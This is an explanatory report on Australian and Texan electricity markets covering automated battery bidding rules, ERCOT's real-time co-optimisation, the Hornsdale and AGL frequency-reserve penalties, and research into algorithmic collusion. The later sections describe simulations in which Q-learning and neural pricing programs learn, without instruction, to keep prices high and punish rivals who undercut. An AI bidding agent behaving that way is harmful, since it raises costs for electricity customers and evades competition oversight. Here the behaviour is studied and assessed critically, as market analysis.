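The Australian Financial Markets Association, which has more than 140 member firms, called the Australian Energy Regulator's move premature in *Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026). A review of the National Electricity Market's wholesale market settings had recommended that market bodies "develop a broader understanding of the risks and opportunities created by algorithmic bidding" and change the rules if needed. Energy ministers then asked the Australian Energy Market Commission to lead that work, which includes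 the concern that bidding programs might keep prices high without an agreement to do so.

AFMA broadly supports auto-bidders, but its members also had complaints. Some found the automated reasons too brief to show a rebid's purpose, which is in tension with Tesla's claim that bidding software can generate explanations for its bids. Others worried that frequent late rebids could stop dispatch from following efficient price signals, or noted that there is little experience of auto-bidders when the market is under stress.

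AFMA prefers the model used on stock exchanges, where a broker may let clients send orders through its computer system without being directly involved. The broker remains responsible for those orders and must have adequate controls, while the company that wrote the system is not liable. AFMA argued that the law the AER relied on to cover suppliers normally applies to "getaway drivers, not car manufacturers".

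### A bulletin in place of a guideline

The AER had planned to publish its final guideline on 16 September 2026. The guideline also had to cover a scheme for scheduling aggregated home devices, and the AER postponed the work after AEMO proposed pausing that scheme. The AER said it would reopen consultation once the scheme was settled and would consider the existing submissions.

On 5 August the AER published *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services* (2026), a compliance bulletin without legal force. The AER repeated that the participant is liable for a breach its software causes, and still holds that a supplier may be liable too if it is directly or indirectly concerned in the breach. On that wording, a supplier that runs a battery's bidding every day seems more likely to be liable than one that only licenses a program, but the courts would have to decide which suppliers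 are liable.

In the bulletin, the AER recommended that participants vet suppliers, make sure they can adapt the software to their own plant, audit its use and plan for failures. It also extended its earlier warning about suppliers' bids that the participant can't check to cover software that participants build themselves. The bulletin doesn't include the tag, the certification duty or the duty to be able to suspend software.

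The AER will accept automatic logs as records if they capture the inputs, decision logic and outputs of each bidding decision. It suggested including the triggers and thresholds behind a rebid. Those cover the whole decision when the software follows a fixed rule, but the log for an optimiser would also need the forecasts and settings. The AER did not specify how much of a learned forecasting model a participant must record.

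The European Union already requires something closer to the March proposals. Under a 2024 amendment to REMIT, its wholesale energy market regulation, companies that use algorithmic trading must notify their national regulator and the EU's energy regulators' agency, and must have risk controls that prevent erroneous orders. The EU defines algorithmic trading almost exactly as the AER defines auto-bidding.

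### Offers and stored energy in Texas

The owner of a battery in Texas offers energy through a single curve that runs from the battery's fastest charging rate to its fastest discharging rate. The curve has up to ten points, each pairing a quantity with a price. Ragsdale (2025), in *Real-Time Co-Optimization + Batteries*, gives an example of a 100 MW battery that charges if the price is below $4 per MWh, discharges if it is above $100, and stays idle in between. The owner can replace the curve at any time, and ERCOT's dispatch program uses the latest version. The owner offers reserve separately.

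The battery also sends ERCOT the energy it now holds, the most and least it may hold, and its current limits for charging and discharging power. The dispatch program uses these values to limit what it awards. Under duration requirements that ERCOT's board approved in June 2025, a battery must be able to sustain regulation reserve for half an hour, contingency reserve for one hour, and non-spinning reserve (a slower backup product) for four hours. A 100 MW battery holding 100 MWh above its minimum could therefore provide 100 MW of contingency reserve but only 25 MW of non-spinning reserve.

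Before December 2025, the company that traded for the battery was responsible for keeping enough energy in it to honour its reserve sales. The new dispatch program awards only as much reserve as the battery's reported charge can support. ERCOT also charges owners a fee when their batteries deviate from instructions by more than about 3% or 3 MW.

The day-ahead market does not check a battery's state of charge, so software that fails to track it can sell more energy than the battery will be able to deliver. The owner then has to buy the shortfall at real-time prices.

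### One calculation for energy and reserve

ERCOT used to assign reserve the day before. A unit that had sold reserve held that capacity back in real time, even if it could have produced energy more cheaply than the units that were running. *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program* (Drake, 2026) describes the replacement, which began on 5 December 2025. ERCOT now assigns energy and reserve together every five minutes, a method called co-optimisation.

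Suppose the grid needs 120 MW of energy and 60 MW of reserve, and has only a battery and a gas plant, each rated at 100 MW. The battery offers energy at $40 per MWh and the gas plant at $90, and neither charges for holding reserve. If the battery sold all 60 MW of reserve the day before, it can supply only 40 MW of energy. The gas plant supplies the other 80 MW, and an hour of energy costs $8,800. Under co-optimisation, the battery supplies 100 MW of energy, and the gas plant supplies 20 MW and holds all the reserve, which lowers the cost to $5,800.

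ERCOT first ran the new system in a closed-loop test with market participants. ERCOT (2025) called the test a "critical milestone" in its September newsletter and planned another for October. On launch day, ERCOT (2025) projected that the system would save more than $1 billion a year and reduce manual actions by operators.

The early results are mostly consistent with the design. Drake found that the real-time program often moved reserve, especially regulation reserve, to different units from those chosen the day before. Batteries' share of contingency reserve rose, while their share fell slightly in non-spinning reserve, where the four-hour requirement favours plants that can run for longer. Fewer transmission lines reached their limits than in November, although differences in weather and demand could explain part of that change.

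After launch, ERCOT corrected the program by changing its solver model and tightening its tolerance, which sets how close to the best possible solution a calculation must come before it stops. A tighter tolerance usually makes a calculation slower. According to ERCOT (2026), day-ahead results were late for nine operating days around June because the program took too long to run, but ERCOT did not link the delays to the new design.

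The clearest improvement was in operators' orders for plants to start outside the market. ERCOT (2026) reported none in February 2026, the first such month in more than two years. The fall may not last, since June's 436 unit-hours would come to more than 5,000 a year if repeated every month. McDonald (2026), in *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT*, put the yearly total at between 202 and 613 from 2017 to 2020, and in the thousands since 2021. June is a month of high demand, so a full year of data will be a fairer test.

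McDonald directs ERCOT's independent market monitor, which thinks ERCOT holds more reserve than it needs. ERCOT has argued that the grid needs extra reserve because batteries run down and renewable output varies. The monitor replies that if this risk were serious, there would have been more shortages, but they have become much rarer. The surplus also makes the new program harder to judge, because prices would probably have stayed low under the old one too.

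### The January 2026 winter storm

Winter Storm Fern, from 23 to 27 January, was the first severe test. Day-ahead reserve prices rose above $100 per megawatt per hour midway through the storm, according to ESS News' *Winter Storm Fern*. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports that there was no energy emergency or systemwide outage, though ice and falling trees cut some local lines.

The new program was most useful on the night of 25 January, when a large generating unit in central Texas tripped and the lines between San Antonio and Houston were at risk of overload. Woodfin (2026) reports in *System Operations Update* that the program moved reserve to other parts of the grid, so that well-placed plants could produce more energy and relieve the lines. This reduced the manual work, but operators still ordered extra units to run, and the local emergency lasted until ten the next morning.

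In Ascend Analytics' *ERCOT Reforms Ace Winter but Iran Conflict and Summer Pose Bigger Test*, Juan Arteaga, an analyst at the energy data firm Enverus, took the absence of blackouts as a sign that the reform was working. That is weak evidence, because demand peaked at 75,922 MW, well below the forecast of 84,500 MW. Schools and businesses closed, oil and gas sites cut their use by about 4,200 MW, and cryptocurrency miners cut theirs by about 4,100 MW. Lower demand and stronger wind on the evening of 25 January also left more energy in the batteries for the next morning. The night of the line overloads is better evidence, because ERCOT can identify something the program did that night.

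### Forecasting how full the batteries will be

Before ordering a plant to start, ERCOT needs to know how much energy batteries will hold several hours later. Its study relies on battery owners' plans, which give an expected state of charge for the start of each hour. Collins (2026), in *Preliminary Response to IMM 2025 State of the Markets Report*, agrees with the independent market monitor (IMM) that these figures affected ERCOT's orders. McDonald calls errors in forecasting battery charge a growing challenge.

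An owner's software may revise its schedule every few minutes, so a plan for six hours ahead can quickly go out of date. ERCOT may start a gas plant it doesn't need if the plan shows too little energy, or have less spare supply in the evening than the study predicted if it shows too much.

Since June 2025, ERCOT's operators have had an hourly machine-learning forecast of the total charge in the state's batteries. The forecast is based on weather-dependent generation, expected demand and the batteries' past behaviour. ERCOT uses it for general awareness, and it doesn't control anything directly.

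### Limits on what a battery may charge

When a line is congested, a plant in the right place may be the only one that can relieve it, and its owner could demand almost any price. ERCOT's program tests for this and can lower a high offer to a cap. ERCOT's *Nodal Protocol Revision Request* (2024) explains that the cap for batteries equalled the highest price anyone may offer, so it never had any effect.

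ERCOT proposed a real cap on the price a battery could bid. King (2025), in *NPRR 1255 Discussion*, explains that it would apply only if the battery failed the competition test and each megawatt it produced took at least 0.2 MW off the congested line. The cap would be the highest price at which the program would still use the battery to relieve the line. If the general price were $50 and the program's limit were $5,000 for each megawatt of relief, the cap for a battery at the 0.2 threshold would be $50 + 0.2 × $5,000 = $1,050.

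Owners objected that there may be good reason to price a nearly empty battery's power higher, since it has little energy left to sell. ERCOT therefore added an exemption for batteries that could sustain less than a quarter of their full power over the next hour. For example, a 100 MW battery with 24 MWh available would be exempt from the cap. In a test on 2023 data, the design affected 0.34% of intervals. ERCOT's *Introduction of Mitigation of ESRs* (2024) was still pending in January 2026. The monitor's August overview covers forecasts of battery charge but not battery offer prices.

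### What each design leaves to the owner's software

AEMO's program, like ERCOT's, co-optimises energy and frequency reserve. The two markets differ mainly in who makes sure a battery can deliver. In the NEM, participants must ensure at all times that their plant can comply with its bids, so the owner's software has to keep adjusting the bids as the battery charges and discharges. In Texas, ERCOT's program does much of that work using the battery's measurements.

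Texas gives the owner's software more freedom to set prices. In the earlier example, the value of a stored MWh dropped from $335 to $187 after a new forecast. A program in the NEM can respond only by moving energy between two prices it submitted the day before, such as $350 and $200. In Texas, it can offer the energy at $335 and then lower the offer to $187.

In both places, the battery's owner still makes the hardest decision, which is how much energy to save for later. ERCOT's dispatch program optimises only the current interval. If the owner's offer curve has a low price at 5 pm, the program will dispatch the battery then, even if the grid will need the energy more at 7 pm.

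ERCOT's check also depends on the data it receives. If a faulty sensor overstates a battery's charge, the program could award reserve that the battery can't sustain. ERCOT's own settings matter as much. For example, the zero ramp rate shut some large customers out of a reserve product.

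## The Hornsdale battery's undelivered frequency reserve in 2019

For almost four months in 2019, Neoen sold frequency reserve that the Hornsdale battery could not fully deliver, because a software update had changed one number in the battery's settings. In June 2022 the Federal Court ordered Hornsdale Power Reserve Pty Ltd, the Neoen company that operates the battery, to pay a $900,000 penalty. The company admitted the breaches and agreed a statement of facts with the AER, so most of this account is undisputed.

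### One changed setting

At 10:05 a.m. on 23 July 2019, Tesla, which helped to operate and maintain the battery under contract, updated the battery's firmware (its built-in software). The update changed the battery's droop setting to 3.7%, according to CommBar Matters' *HPR penalised $900,000 for contraventions relating to provision of back-up services*, a barristers' summary of the judgment. The setting agreed when the battery was registered to sell reserve was 1.7%. Neoen told Energy-Storage.news that the upgrade was "defective" and the breach accidental (*Hornsdale Power Reserve issued with penalty for failure to deliver contingency services*, 2022).

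A higher droop percentage means a weaker response, because frequency has to move further before the battery reaches full power. Hornsdale's inverters also ignored errors smaller than 0.15 Hz when providing contingency reserve, the kind that covers sudden losses. The formula in AEMO's *Battery Energy Storage System guide to Contingency FCAS registration* (2023) can be rearranged as:

change in output = P × (Δf − 0.15) ÷ (50 × droop)

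Here P is the battery's power rating and Δf is how far the frequency is from 50 Hz. On the mainland, AEMO uses a battery's response at 49.5 Hz to work out how much reserve it can sell. Hornsdale was then rated at 100 MW, so with 1.7% droop its output should have risen by 100 × 0.35 ÷ 0.85 = 41 MW, the amount the company was offering. With 3.7% droop it would rise by only 100 × 0.35 ÷ 1.85 = 19 MW.

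That is 46% of the promised response, and the share is the same at any frequency down to 49 Hz, where a correctly set battery reaches full power. With the wrong setting, Hornsdale would have reached full power only at 48 Hz. AEMO also uses 48 Hz as the limit for Tasmania, which allows wider swings in frequency, but the match may be a coincidence.

The company kept offering the full 41 MW. It made 690 offers, or one a day for each of the six contingency products that existed in 2019. AEMO's dispatch program sent the battery 185,738 instructions to stand ready, about 94% of the maximum possible for six products in that time. AEMO paid $6.43 million for this service.

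### The Kogan Creek trip

On 9 October 2019 the Kogan Creek coal plant in Queensland tripped, and the grid lost its largest single unit, a 750 MW generator. Frequency fell to 49.6 Hz, according to RenewEconomy's *Regulator takes Tesla big battery to court*. At that frequency the formula gives a response of 29 MW with the correct droop setting and 13.5 MW with the wrong one. RenewEconomy's *AER sues Hornsdale battery* reports that the battery delivered 13.4 MW, so the changed setting explains almost the entire shortfall.

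The battery responded at its usual speed, and no customer lost power. RenewEconomy had also heard that the battery could have delivered more, but that more wasn't needed because its first response had helped to stop the fall in frequency. Output would have risen if frequency had kept falling, but the battery would still have delivered less than half of the required amount.

Press accounts disagree about who found the fault. RenewEconomy initially credited a regular AEMO audit of reserve payments, about a month after the trip. Its later report, *Tesla big battery fined for failing to deliver promised capacity*, said Neoen discovered the problem and told AEMO. The court's findings fit the audit account better. Justice Anthony Besanko counted the company's weak performance monitoring against it, and found that it repaid the money at AEMO's request. InDaily's *SA’s big battery operator fined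 over rules breach* (2022) also reports that AEMO referred the matter to the AER after the trip, and that Tesla later traced the fault to the July update.

Tesla restored the correct setting on 14 November. Energy-Storage.news gave the end date as 14 August, which would make the breach three weeks long instead of sixteen. The company repaid $3.38 million, 53% of what it had received, a share close to the 54% of the reserve that was missing.

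### Why no routine check found the fault

AEMO pays for contingency reserve by the amount on standby, not the amount delivered in a disturbance. In *Australian Energy Regulator v AGL Loy Yang Marketing Pty Ltd*, a later judgment about similar failures, Button (2023) explains that non-delivery is hard to detect partly because this reserve is rarely used. AEMO's program accepted Hornsdale's correctly formatted bids, and the payments arrived as usual, without any measurement of what the inverters would do at 49.5 Hz.

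The shortfall was also hard to detect in ordinary operation. The rules required frequency to stay between 49.85 and 50.15 Hz at least 99% of the time, apart from disturbances, and within that band neither the correct nor the incorrect settings produced a response. At 49.8 Hz, the battery should have added 5.9 MW but would have added only 2.7 MW. A gap of about 3 MW is easy to miss in a battery that is also charging, discharging and following AEMO's regulation signals.

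AEMO's registration test would have revealed the fault within minutes. An engineer feeds the controller a simulated frequency, holds it at 50 Hz for 20 seconds and then lowers it to 49.5 Hz over four seconds. The test would have shown if the battery's output rose by 19 MW instead of 41 MW. But this test is part of registration, and the firmware changed afterwards. The company either didn't repeat the test after the update or didn't act on the result.

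The inverters correctly followed a fixed formula that contained the wrong number. The fault did not involve a learned model. A bidding program such as Autobidder takes as an input the amount of reserve a battery can provide, so a better price forecast would not have helped.

### A fair penalty or an easy target

The AER took the company to court in September 2021 mainly because of the risk that the undelivered reserve had posed to the grid. AEMO decides how much reserve to buy on the assumption that every seller can deliver. Clare Savage, then chair of the AER, said generators had to "do what they say they can do" if the grid was to stay reliable as it took on more renewable power.

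The two sides jointly proposed the $900,000 penalty, and Besanko accepted it. He weighed the seriousness, number and duration of the breaches, along with the poor monitoring, against the company's honest mistake and quick correction. The breaches caused no actual loss or damage. According to the AER's *Contingency Frequency Control Ancillary Services (FCAS) Compliance Bulletin* (2022), the court also considered how hard such faults are to detect. This difficulty is a good reason to penalise even harmless mistakes, since an owner who only has to return the money has little incentive to look for them.

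Many people in the industry thought the AER was being too hard on a valuable new technology. CS Energy, the state-owned company that owns Kogan Creek, had paid only $200,000 after its generators repeatedly failed to deliver reserve, and the AER had not taken it to court. A source close to the Hornsdale case told pv magazine that the AER had originally wanted about $10 million (*Big battery breach*, 2022). Guillaume Roger of Monash University said the failure had "no material impact on the grid". Dan Cass of The Australia Institute, a think tank, warned that the case could deter investment in batteries.

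RenewEconomy also questioned whether the case met the AER's own threshold for going to court, asking how Hornsdale had shown "blatant" disregard for the law. Hornsdale hadn't, but the threshold also covers conduct that could cause significant harm. Others objected that the regulator penalised the battery and not the coal plant whose trip started the event. That comparison is weak because AEMO buys reserve knowing that large generators sometimes trip.

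The critics had a stronger case about the size of the effect. The 16 MW shortfall was about 2% of the generation lost, and Georgios Konstantinou of the University of New South Wales doubted that any setting at Hornsdale would have made a difference. He also expected promised reserves to matter more as batteries replace coal and gas plants. By the same formula, 9,000 MW of batteries, roughly the NEM's present fleet, could add about 3,700 MW at 49.5 Hz with the correct droop and 1,700 MW with Hornsdale's wrong one. The lower figure is an extreme case, since one faulty update is unlikely to reach every battery.

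### The same failure at coal plants

The complaint of a double standard became harder to sustain in October 2023, when the Federal Court ordered two subsidiaries of AGL, a large Australian energy company, to pay $6 million for similar breaches. Generators at their Loy Yang A and Bayswater coal plants had a "frequency influence" setting that controlled how they responded to disturbances. The setting was off for long periods while AGL's traders kept selling reserve.

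At Loy Yang, operators had switched the function off for sound reasons, including a boiler leak and an erratic speed signal, but they did not tell the traders, who did not check. The cause at Bayswater was closer to Hornsdale's. AGL had installed a new digital control system that, unlike the old one, had a switch for the function. Engineers tested the function successfully, but both generators returned to service with it switched off.

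| Company | Fault | Time affected | Repaid | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS Energy | Generators responded too little or too slowly | Incidents over about 2½ years | $1.3 million | $200,000 |
| Hornsdale Power Reserve | Wrong droop setting | Almost 4 months | $3.4 million | $900,000 |
| AGL Loy Yang | Frequency response off | Periods over 5 months | $0.7 million | $2.8 million |
| AGL Macquarie (Bayswater) | Frequency response partly off | Periods over almost 2 years | $1.9 million | $3.2 million |

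Hornsdale's penalty was about a quarter of what it repaid, while AGL Loy Yang's was about four times what it repaid. Justice Button noted that Hornsdale was a much smaller company, its breaches were shorter and an outside contractor had made the change. The coal companies' penalties show that the AER was willing to pursue coal plants for the same kind of failure, though they don't settle whether it should have sued Hornsdale.

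The AGL case also shows that a real disturbance exposes a fault only if someone checks the response. Loy Yang's affected generators missed 26 significant disturbances. AGL noticed that one generator had responded incorrectly on 28 January 2020, but decided after a review that nothing more was needed. AEMO found the problem from high-speed recordings of two other January disturbances and told AGL in June. At Bayswater, mechanical governors still provided part of the response, which helped hide the fault through 261 disturbances over nearly two years.

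### Checks since the case

The AER published its compliance bulletin in February 2022 and updated it that October because of the Hornsdale judgment. The bulletin treats a firmware update as a change to the plant, so the owner should consider the effect on reserve beforehand and fix any problem found in testing before selling reserve again. The owner should also check the plant's response whenever frequency leaves the normal band, even if a contractor runs the equipment. AEMO provides a spreadsheet for comparing recorded power with the response a unit was required to deliver.

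The bulletin also recommends automatic alerts when a setting changes. An alert on the droop setting would probably have caught Hornsdale's fault on the first day, but the bulletin is guidance and does not itself require owners to install one. It describes automated bidding as less prone to human error than manual bidding but more exposed to system error, so staff should step in when an offer no longer matches what the plant can do.

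AEMO has since proposed clearer registration tests, based partly on what it learned from compliance assessments. According to its *FCAS Registration Guides (BESS, and Wind Farms and Solar Farms) Consultation* (2026), final versions were planned for September. Better registration tests would help with new batteries, but Hornsdale met the requirements when it registered and lost the capability later.

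A 2024 rule change, AEMC's *Clarifying MPFR for scheduled BDUs*, makes clear that batteries' frequency settings must not change after registration without AEMO's approval. It also allows AEMO to ask for a signal showing the status of a plant's frequency controller. A signal that showed only "on" or "off" would have revealed AGL's fault but not Hornsdale's, because Hornsdale's controller was on but had the wrong droop setting. The approval rule might not have helped either, because Neoen did not know the setting had changed.

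The same reform requires large batteries to help correct frequency whenever they are charging or discharging. Their responses to small, everyday frequency deviations could reveal a wrong droop setting long before a major disturbance. But AEMC's *Clarifying mandatory PFR for bidirectional plant* (2024) exempts batteries that are at rest or providing only contingency reserve, so a battery that spends most of its time on standby would have far fewer of these responses to check.

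## Whether separate learning programs can keep prices high without an agreement

The concern that energy ministers passed to the AEMC is about bidding programs that all work as intended, unlike the fault at Hornsdale, which was a wrong setting in one battery that a short test would have found. If each program learns that cutting its price lowers its later profits, competing owners could end up charging high prices without ever contacting each other, which economists call tacit collusion.

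### The gain from undercutting and the loss that follows

Suppose two owners each have a 100 MW battery, customers need 100 MW for an hour, and nobody else can supply it. A stored MWh is worth $100 to either owner. If both offer their energy at $300, they split the sale and each earns $10,000 (50 MWh × $200). An owner who offers at $299 instead sells the full 100 MWh and earns $19,900. If they met only once, both would have a reason to undercut, and the price would fall towards $100.

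If they meet every day, an owner who undercuts today also has to think about tomorrow, when the rival may respond with a low price of its own. Let C be the profit per round while both keep the price high, D the profit from undercutting once, and P the profit per round during the price war that follows. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar earned in the next round. Keeping the price high is worth C ÷ (1 − δ), and undercutting is worth D + δP ÷ (1 − δ), so the high price lasts if

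δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − P)

In the example, a permanent price war leaves no profit, so P is zero and the threshold is 9,900 ÷ 19,900, or about one half. A short war can also deter undercutting. If δ is close to 1, two rounds without profit cost the undercutter nearly $20,000, about twice what it gained.

With n equal owners who split the sale, keeping prices high requires a discount factor of at least about 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 for ten owners. This is easy to meet in a market that runs every five minutes, because at 10% annual interest a dollar five minutes from now is worth about 0.999999 of a dollar today. In practice, owners may struggle to detect undercutting, because wind and demand also move the price. An owner may also gain more from undercutting rivals on a single evening at $15,000 per MWh than it loses from months of punishment at ordinary prices.

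### How a program could learn to punish

A reinforcement-learning program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earned the most. In a simple version called Q-learning, the program keeps a table with one value for each action in each situation, or state. For a pricing program, the state might be the prices that both firms charged in the last round. After choosing action a in state s, the program earns a profit π, arrives in a new state and updates one entry:

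new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (π + δ × the highest Q in the new state)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets. For the two batteries, suppose α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, with values in thousands of dollars. Keeping the price high is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 200. If the table's entry for undercutting is 205, the program undercuts and earns about 20. Its rival responds with low prices, and the best value in the new state is 170. The entry for undercutting falls to 0.85 × 205 + 0.15 × (20 + 0.95 × 170) = 201.5. A second such result lowers it to 198.5, which is below 200, so the program keeps its price high. It does this without any instruction to cooperate, and the only information about the rival in its table is past prices.

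*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that pairs of such programs can learn this behaviour from scratch. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round. It began by pricing at random and did so less and less often. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, the programs reached 70% to 90% across a wide range of learning settings. In the experiment that the researchers examined most closely, the figure was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

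High profits alone don't prove collusion, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other typically cut its own price in the next round, and both returned to the old level, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers made the programs give less weight to future profits by lowering δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. Werner, in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), found that the most successful programs in a simplified market followed a simple rule, repeating a price that paid well and otherwise changing it.

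With mid-range settings, the programs of Calvano and colleagues took 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which is about eight years of five-minute intervals in the NEM. Prices started to rise much earlier. A company could also train its program in a simulator, but real rivals may respond differently from the simulated ones.

### Batteries, and collusion by mistake

Abada and Lambin appear to have been the first to apply this method to batteries, in *Algorithms in Power Markets*. In their simulation, a few companies each ran a fleet of household batteries with a Q-learning program that relied on past market prices. The programs "systematically" reached outcomes that this early summary called collusive. Adding another player that tried to maximise the benefit to society made little difference.

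In their full paper, Abada and Lambin (2020, *Artificial Intelligence*) were more cautious. They wrote of "seemingly collusive" decisions, which might come from poor exploration rather than a sophisticated strategy. For example, a program may try undercutting early on, while its rival is still pricing at random and happens to price low. The trial earns little, so the program's table records a low value for undercutting. As random trials die out, it never tries undercutting again. Its price stays high even though undercutting would now be profitable and no threat deters it.

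Later work supported that explanation. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, concluded that too little exploration can produce these high profits and that more sophisticated algorithms might make markets more competitive. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reported that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even in markets where collusion is impossible by design.

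Customers pay the same whether prices are high because the programs have made a mistake or because they punish undercutting. If the cause is a mistake, an owner with a better program will find that undercutting is profitable and prices should fall, but if the cause is punishment, better programs may keep prices high more reliably.

Programs may be able to keep prices high without learning. Schimeczek, Nitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding avalanches*, used optimisers to simulate competing storage units in the German market. Units that ignored their effect on prices all charged and discharged at the same times. This wiped out the price differences they were trying to exploit and caused large losses. To avoid this, the researchers had each unit estimate the output of all storage from its own plan. A unit that usually supplies a tenth of the total assumes that ten times its own output will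 reach the market. It then has a reason to hold back, as does every other unit that calculates the same way. The paper warns that one of its strategies is based on "implicit collusion", needs only data that real operators could get, and might call for antitrust rules.

### A test with four generators

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, looked for punishment in a simulated power market with transmission lines. The market has seven locations and four generators of 35 to 42 MW each. Total demand is 66, 85 or 96 MW, so any three generators could supply it if the lines had no limits. When a line is full, prices differ between locations and a generator may face little local competition.

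Each generator's program learned one number, which set how steeply its offer price rose with output. After each round, the program observed its own output and profit and the price at every location, but not the other generators' bids or profits. It used neural networks instead of a table and trained for 100,000 rounds. During training, the networks that scored its choices could use information about the whole market. Once trained, each program based its bids on its private history.

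The researchers trained the programs in 18 versions of the market, varying demand, the differences between generators' costs, and whether line limits applied. Prices were generally only modestly above the competitive level without line limits but much higher with them, especially when demand was high and costs were similar. They then picked three versions with line limits for closer study because prices were high, the programs' behaviour was fairly stable, and at least one generator could have earned more in the short run by changing its bid.

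They ran three tests on each:

- **Punishment:** They forced one generator to maximise its immediate profit. Collusion predicts that the others will lower their bids for a while, hurt the deviating generator and then return to their old bids.
- **Short-sightedness:** They retrained the programs with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit. Collusion should then be much harder to learn.
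- **Profitable deviation:** They let the generators take turns choosing the most profitable reply to the others' bids. Under collusion, the first to deviate should gain at first but end up worse off as the rest respond.

| Demand | Cost differences | Punishment | Short-sightedness | Profitable deviation | Researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Supports collusion | Supports collusion | Supports collusion | Consistent with collusion |
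| Low | Medium | Supports collusion | Supports collusion | Supports collusion | Consistent with collusion |
| Medium | High | No support | No support | No support | Market power from line limits |

In the low-demand market with high cost differences, all three rivals punished the generator that deviated. With medium cost differences, two of them reacted strongly while the third barely changed its bids, perhaps because the other two could punish the deviation without it. In the medium-demand market, no rival responded and the deviating generator kept its gain.

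The short-sightedness result is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou expected bids to fall, but many stayed high, probably because congested power lines gave the generators market power whether or not they planned ahead. They still counted the result as support because the punishment disappeared. But a program with almost no memory can hardly punish an earlier move, so the punishment was almost certain to disappear. The case for collusion therefore rests mainly on the other two tests.

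Two passes out of three also can't be used to estimate how common collusion would be, because the researchers chose the most suspicious cases and adapted their network from one designed to allow strong collusion. They call their results an "alarm bell" rather than conclusive.

### Is the NEM a likely place for it?

Staff at the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) argued in an internal paper that the National Electricity Market (NEM) has most of the features that make collusion easier. A megawatt-hour is the same product whoever sells it, and customers barely reduce their use when wholesale prices rise. New plants are expensive and slow to connect, and the ten largest companies produced nearly 80% of the NEM's electricity in 2023. Five-minute settlement also makes companies compete 288 times a day instead of 48. RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion*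 reports that the commission published the paper more than a year after it was completed.

They can also see a lot of what their rivals are doing. AEMO publishes detailed forecasts of the limits on its network, and some software companies use them to estimate each competitor's output for the rest of the day. Companies can pay to run an offline version of AEMO's dispatch program to see how a different bid might have changed the price.

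The staff paper gives an example in which every generator withholds 10% of the quantity in its seven cheapest price bands. AEMO then has to accept more expensive offers, and every generator receives the higher price. Each company risks only a small part of its sales if the others don't follow. The example shows why the arrangement would appeal to generators, but not how separate programs would arrive at it.

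Fixed-price contracts weaken the incentive to raise market prices. A company that has sold 80 MW of a 100 MW plant's output at a fixed price gains from a higher market price only on the other 20 MW. The staff expected this to reduce the risk, but less so over time, because new contracts would reflect the higher prices.

They also suggested publishing less information that reveals competitors' strategies, for example by delaying the release of past bids. Publishing less would hinder collusion but also make it harder for outside analysts to spot. The suggestion is also in some tension with Prakash's recommendation that AEMO run its forecasts more often.

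In Currently Speaking's *Bidding algorithms*, Declan Kelly called tacit collusion in the NEM "a long bow to draw". Kelly is the regulatory policy manager at Flow Power, an electricity retailer, according to WattClarity, which republished the article. Kelly argued that owners still set their own limits and strategies, and that their aims differ. One battery may belong to a retailer that wants protection from high prices, while another earns its money under a long-term contract. Kelly also argued that software suppliers have little reason to build a colluding program, and that an owner who stops cooperating can profit. In Kelly's view, the number of participants and the complexity of the market might make collusion impossible.

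Some of these arguments are stronger than others. An owner's contract can remove the incentive, which the simulations ignore. Differences in cost matter less. When Calvano and colleagues set one firm's cost at a quarter of the other's, the profit gain fell only from 85% to 71%. A firm can profit by undercutting the others, but this doesn't rule out collusion, because punishment can deter it. Suppliers' intentions don't rule it out either, because nobody designed the simulated programs to collude. Kelly also describes such collusion as illegal, but the AEMC staff cite a legal scholar, Chan (2021), who argued that Australian competition law does not prohibit algorithmic collusion in the NEM.

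Kelly's best argument is that batteries bring new competitors into a market that a few large companies have dominated. Later prices across the NEM as a whole fit that view, because the price spreads that batteries earn fell 85% in a year while the battery fleet more than doubled. A single region can still have little competition for a few hours, and the evidence of high prices is clearest in those cases.

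### One owner acting alone

A company has market power if it can raise the price by changing its own offers. Unlike tacit collusion, using market power requires no cooperation from rivals and no punishment, and it is generally legal in the NEM. AER's *Electricity prices above $5,000 per MWh* (2025) describes a case involving batteries. In July and August 2025, work on a transmission line required South Australia to supply its own frequency reserve. This included reserve that can lower frequency within a second, which only batteries and other fast equipment can provide.

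AGL and Neoen owned 74% of the registered capacity. During the high-priced periods, AEMO needed about 101 MW on average, more than the roughly 90 MW that all other suppliers had combined. AGL offered 78% of its capacity above $5,000 per MW, and Neoen offered 54% of its capacity above that price. Their batteries set the price in all 215 high-priced five-minute intervals, and the product cost about $47 million that quarter. The market's safety mechanism eventually capped reserve prices in the state at $600.

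On 16 August, for example, AEMO needed about 99 MW and had 89 MW of offers below $5,000. Either company could have ended the shortage by lowering its offers above $5,000, which came to 68 MW for Neoen and 80 MW for AGL. But Neoen had also offered about 51 MW below $5,000, and AEMO paid the full market price for whatever it bought of that. The price averaged as much as $19,841 over half an hour, and Neoen would have lost most of this revenue by offering everything cheaply. The same reasoning applied to AGL, so each company had a motive for its high offers that did not depend on fear of retaliation.

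The AER attributed the prices to the two companies' "structural dominance" and did not allege collusion. Its figures can be explained without coordination, though they don't rule it out. They also don't show that software was responsible. The companies made most of the expensive offers at least a day ahead, and the AER did not say whether a person or a program chose them.

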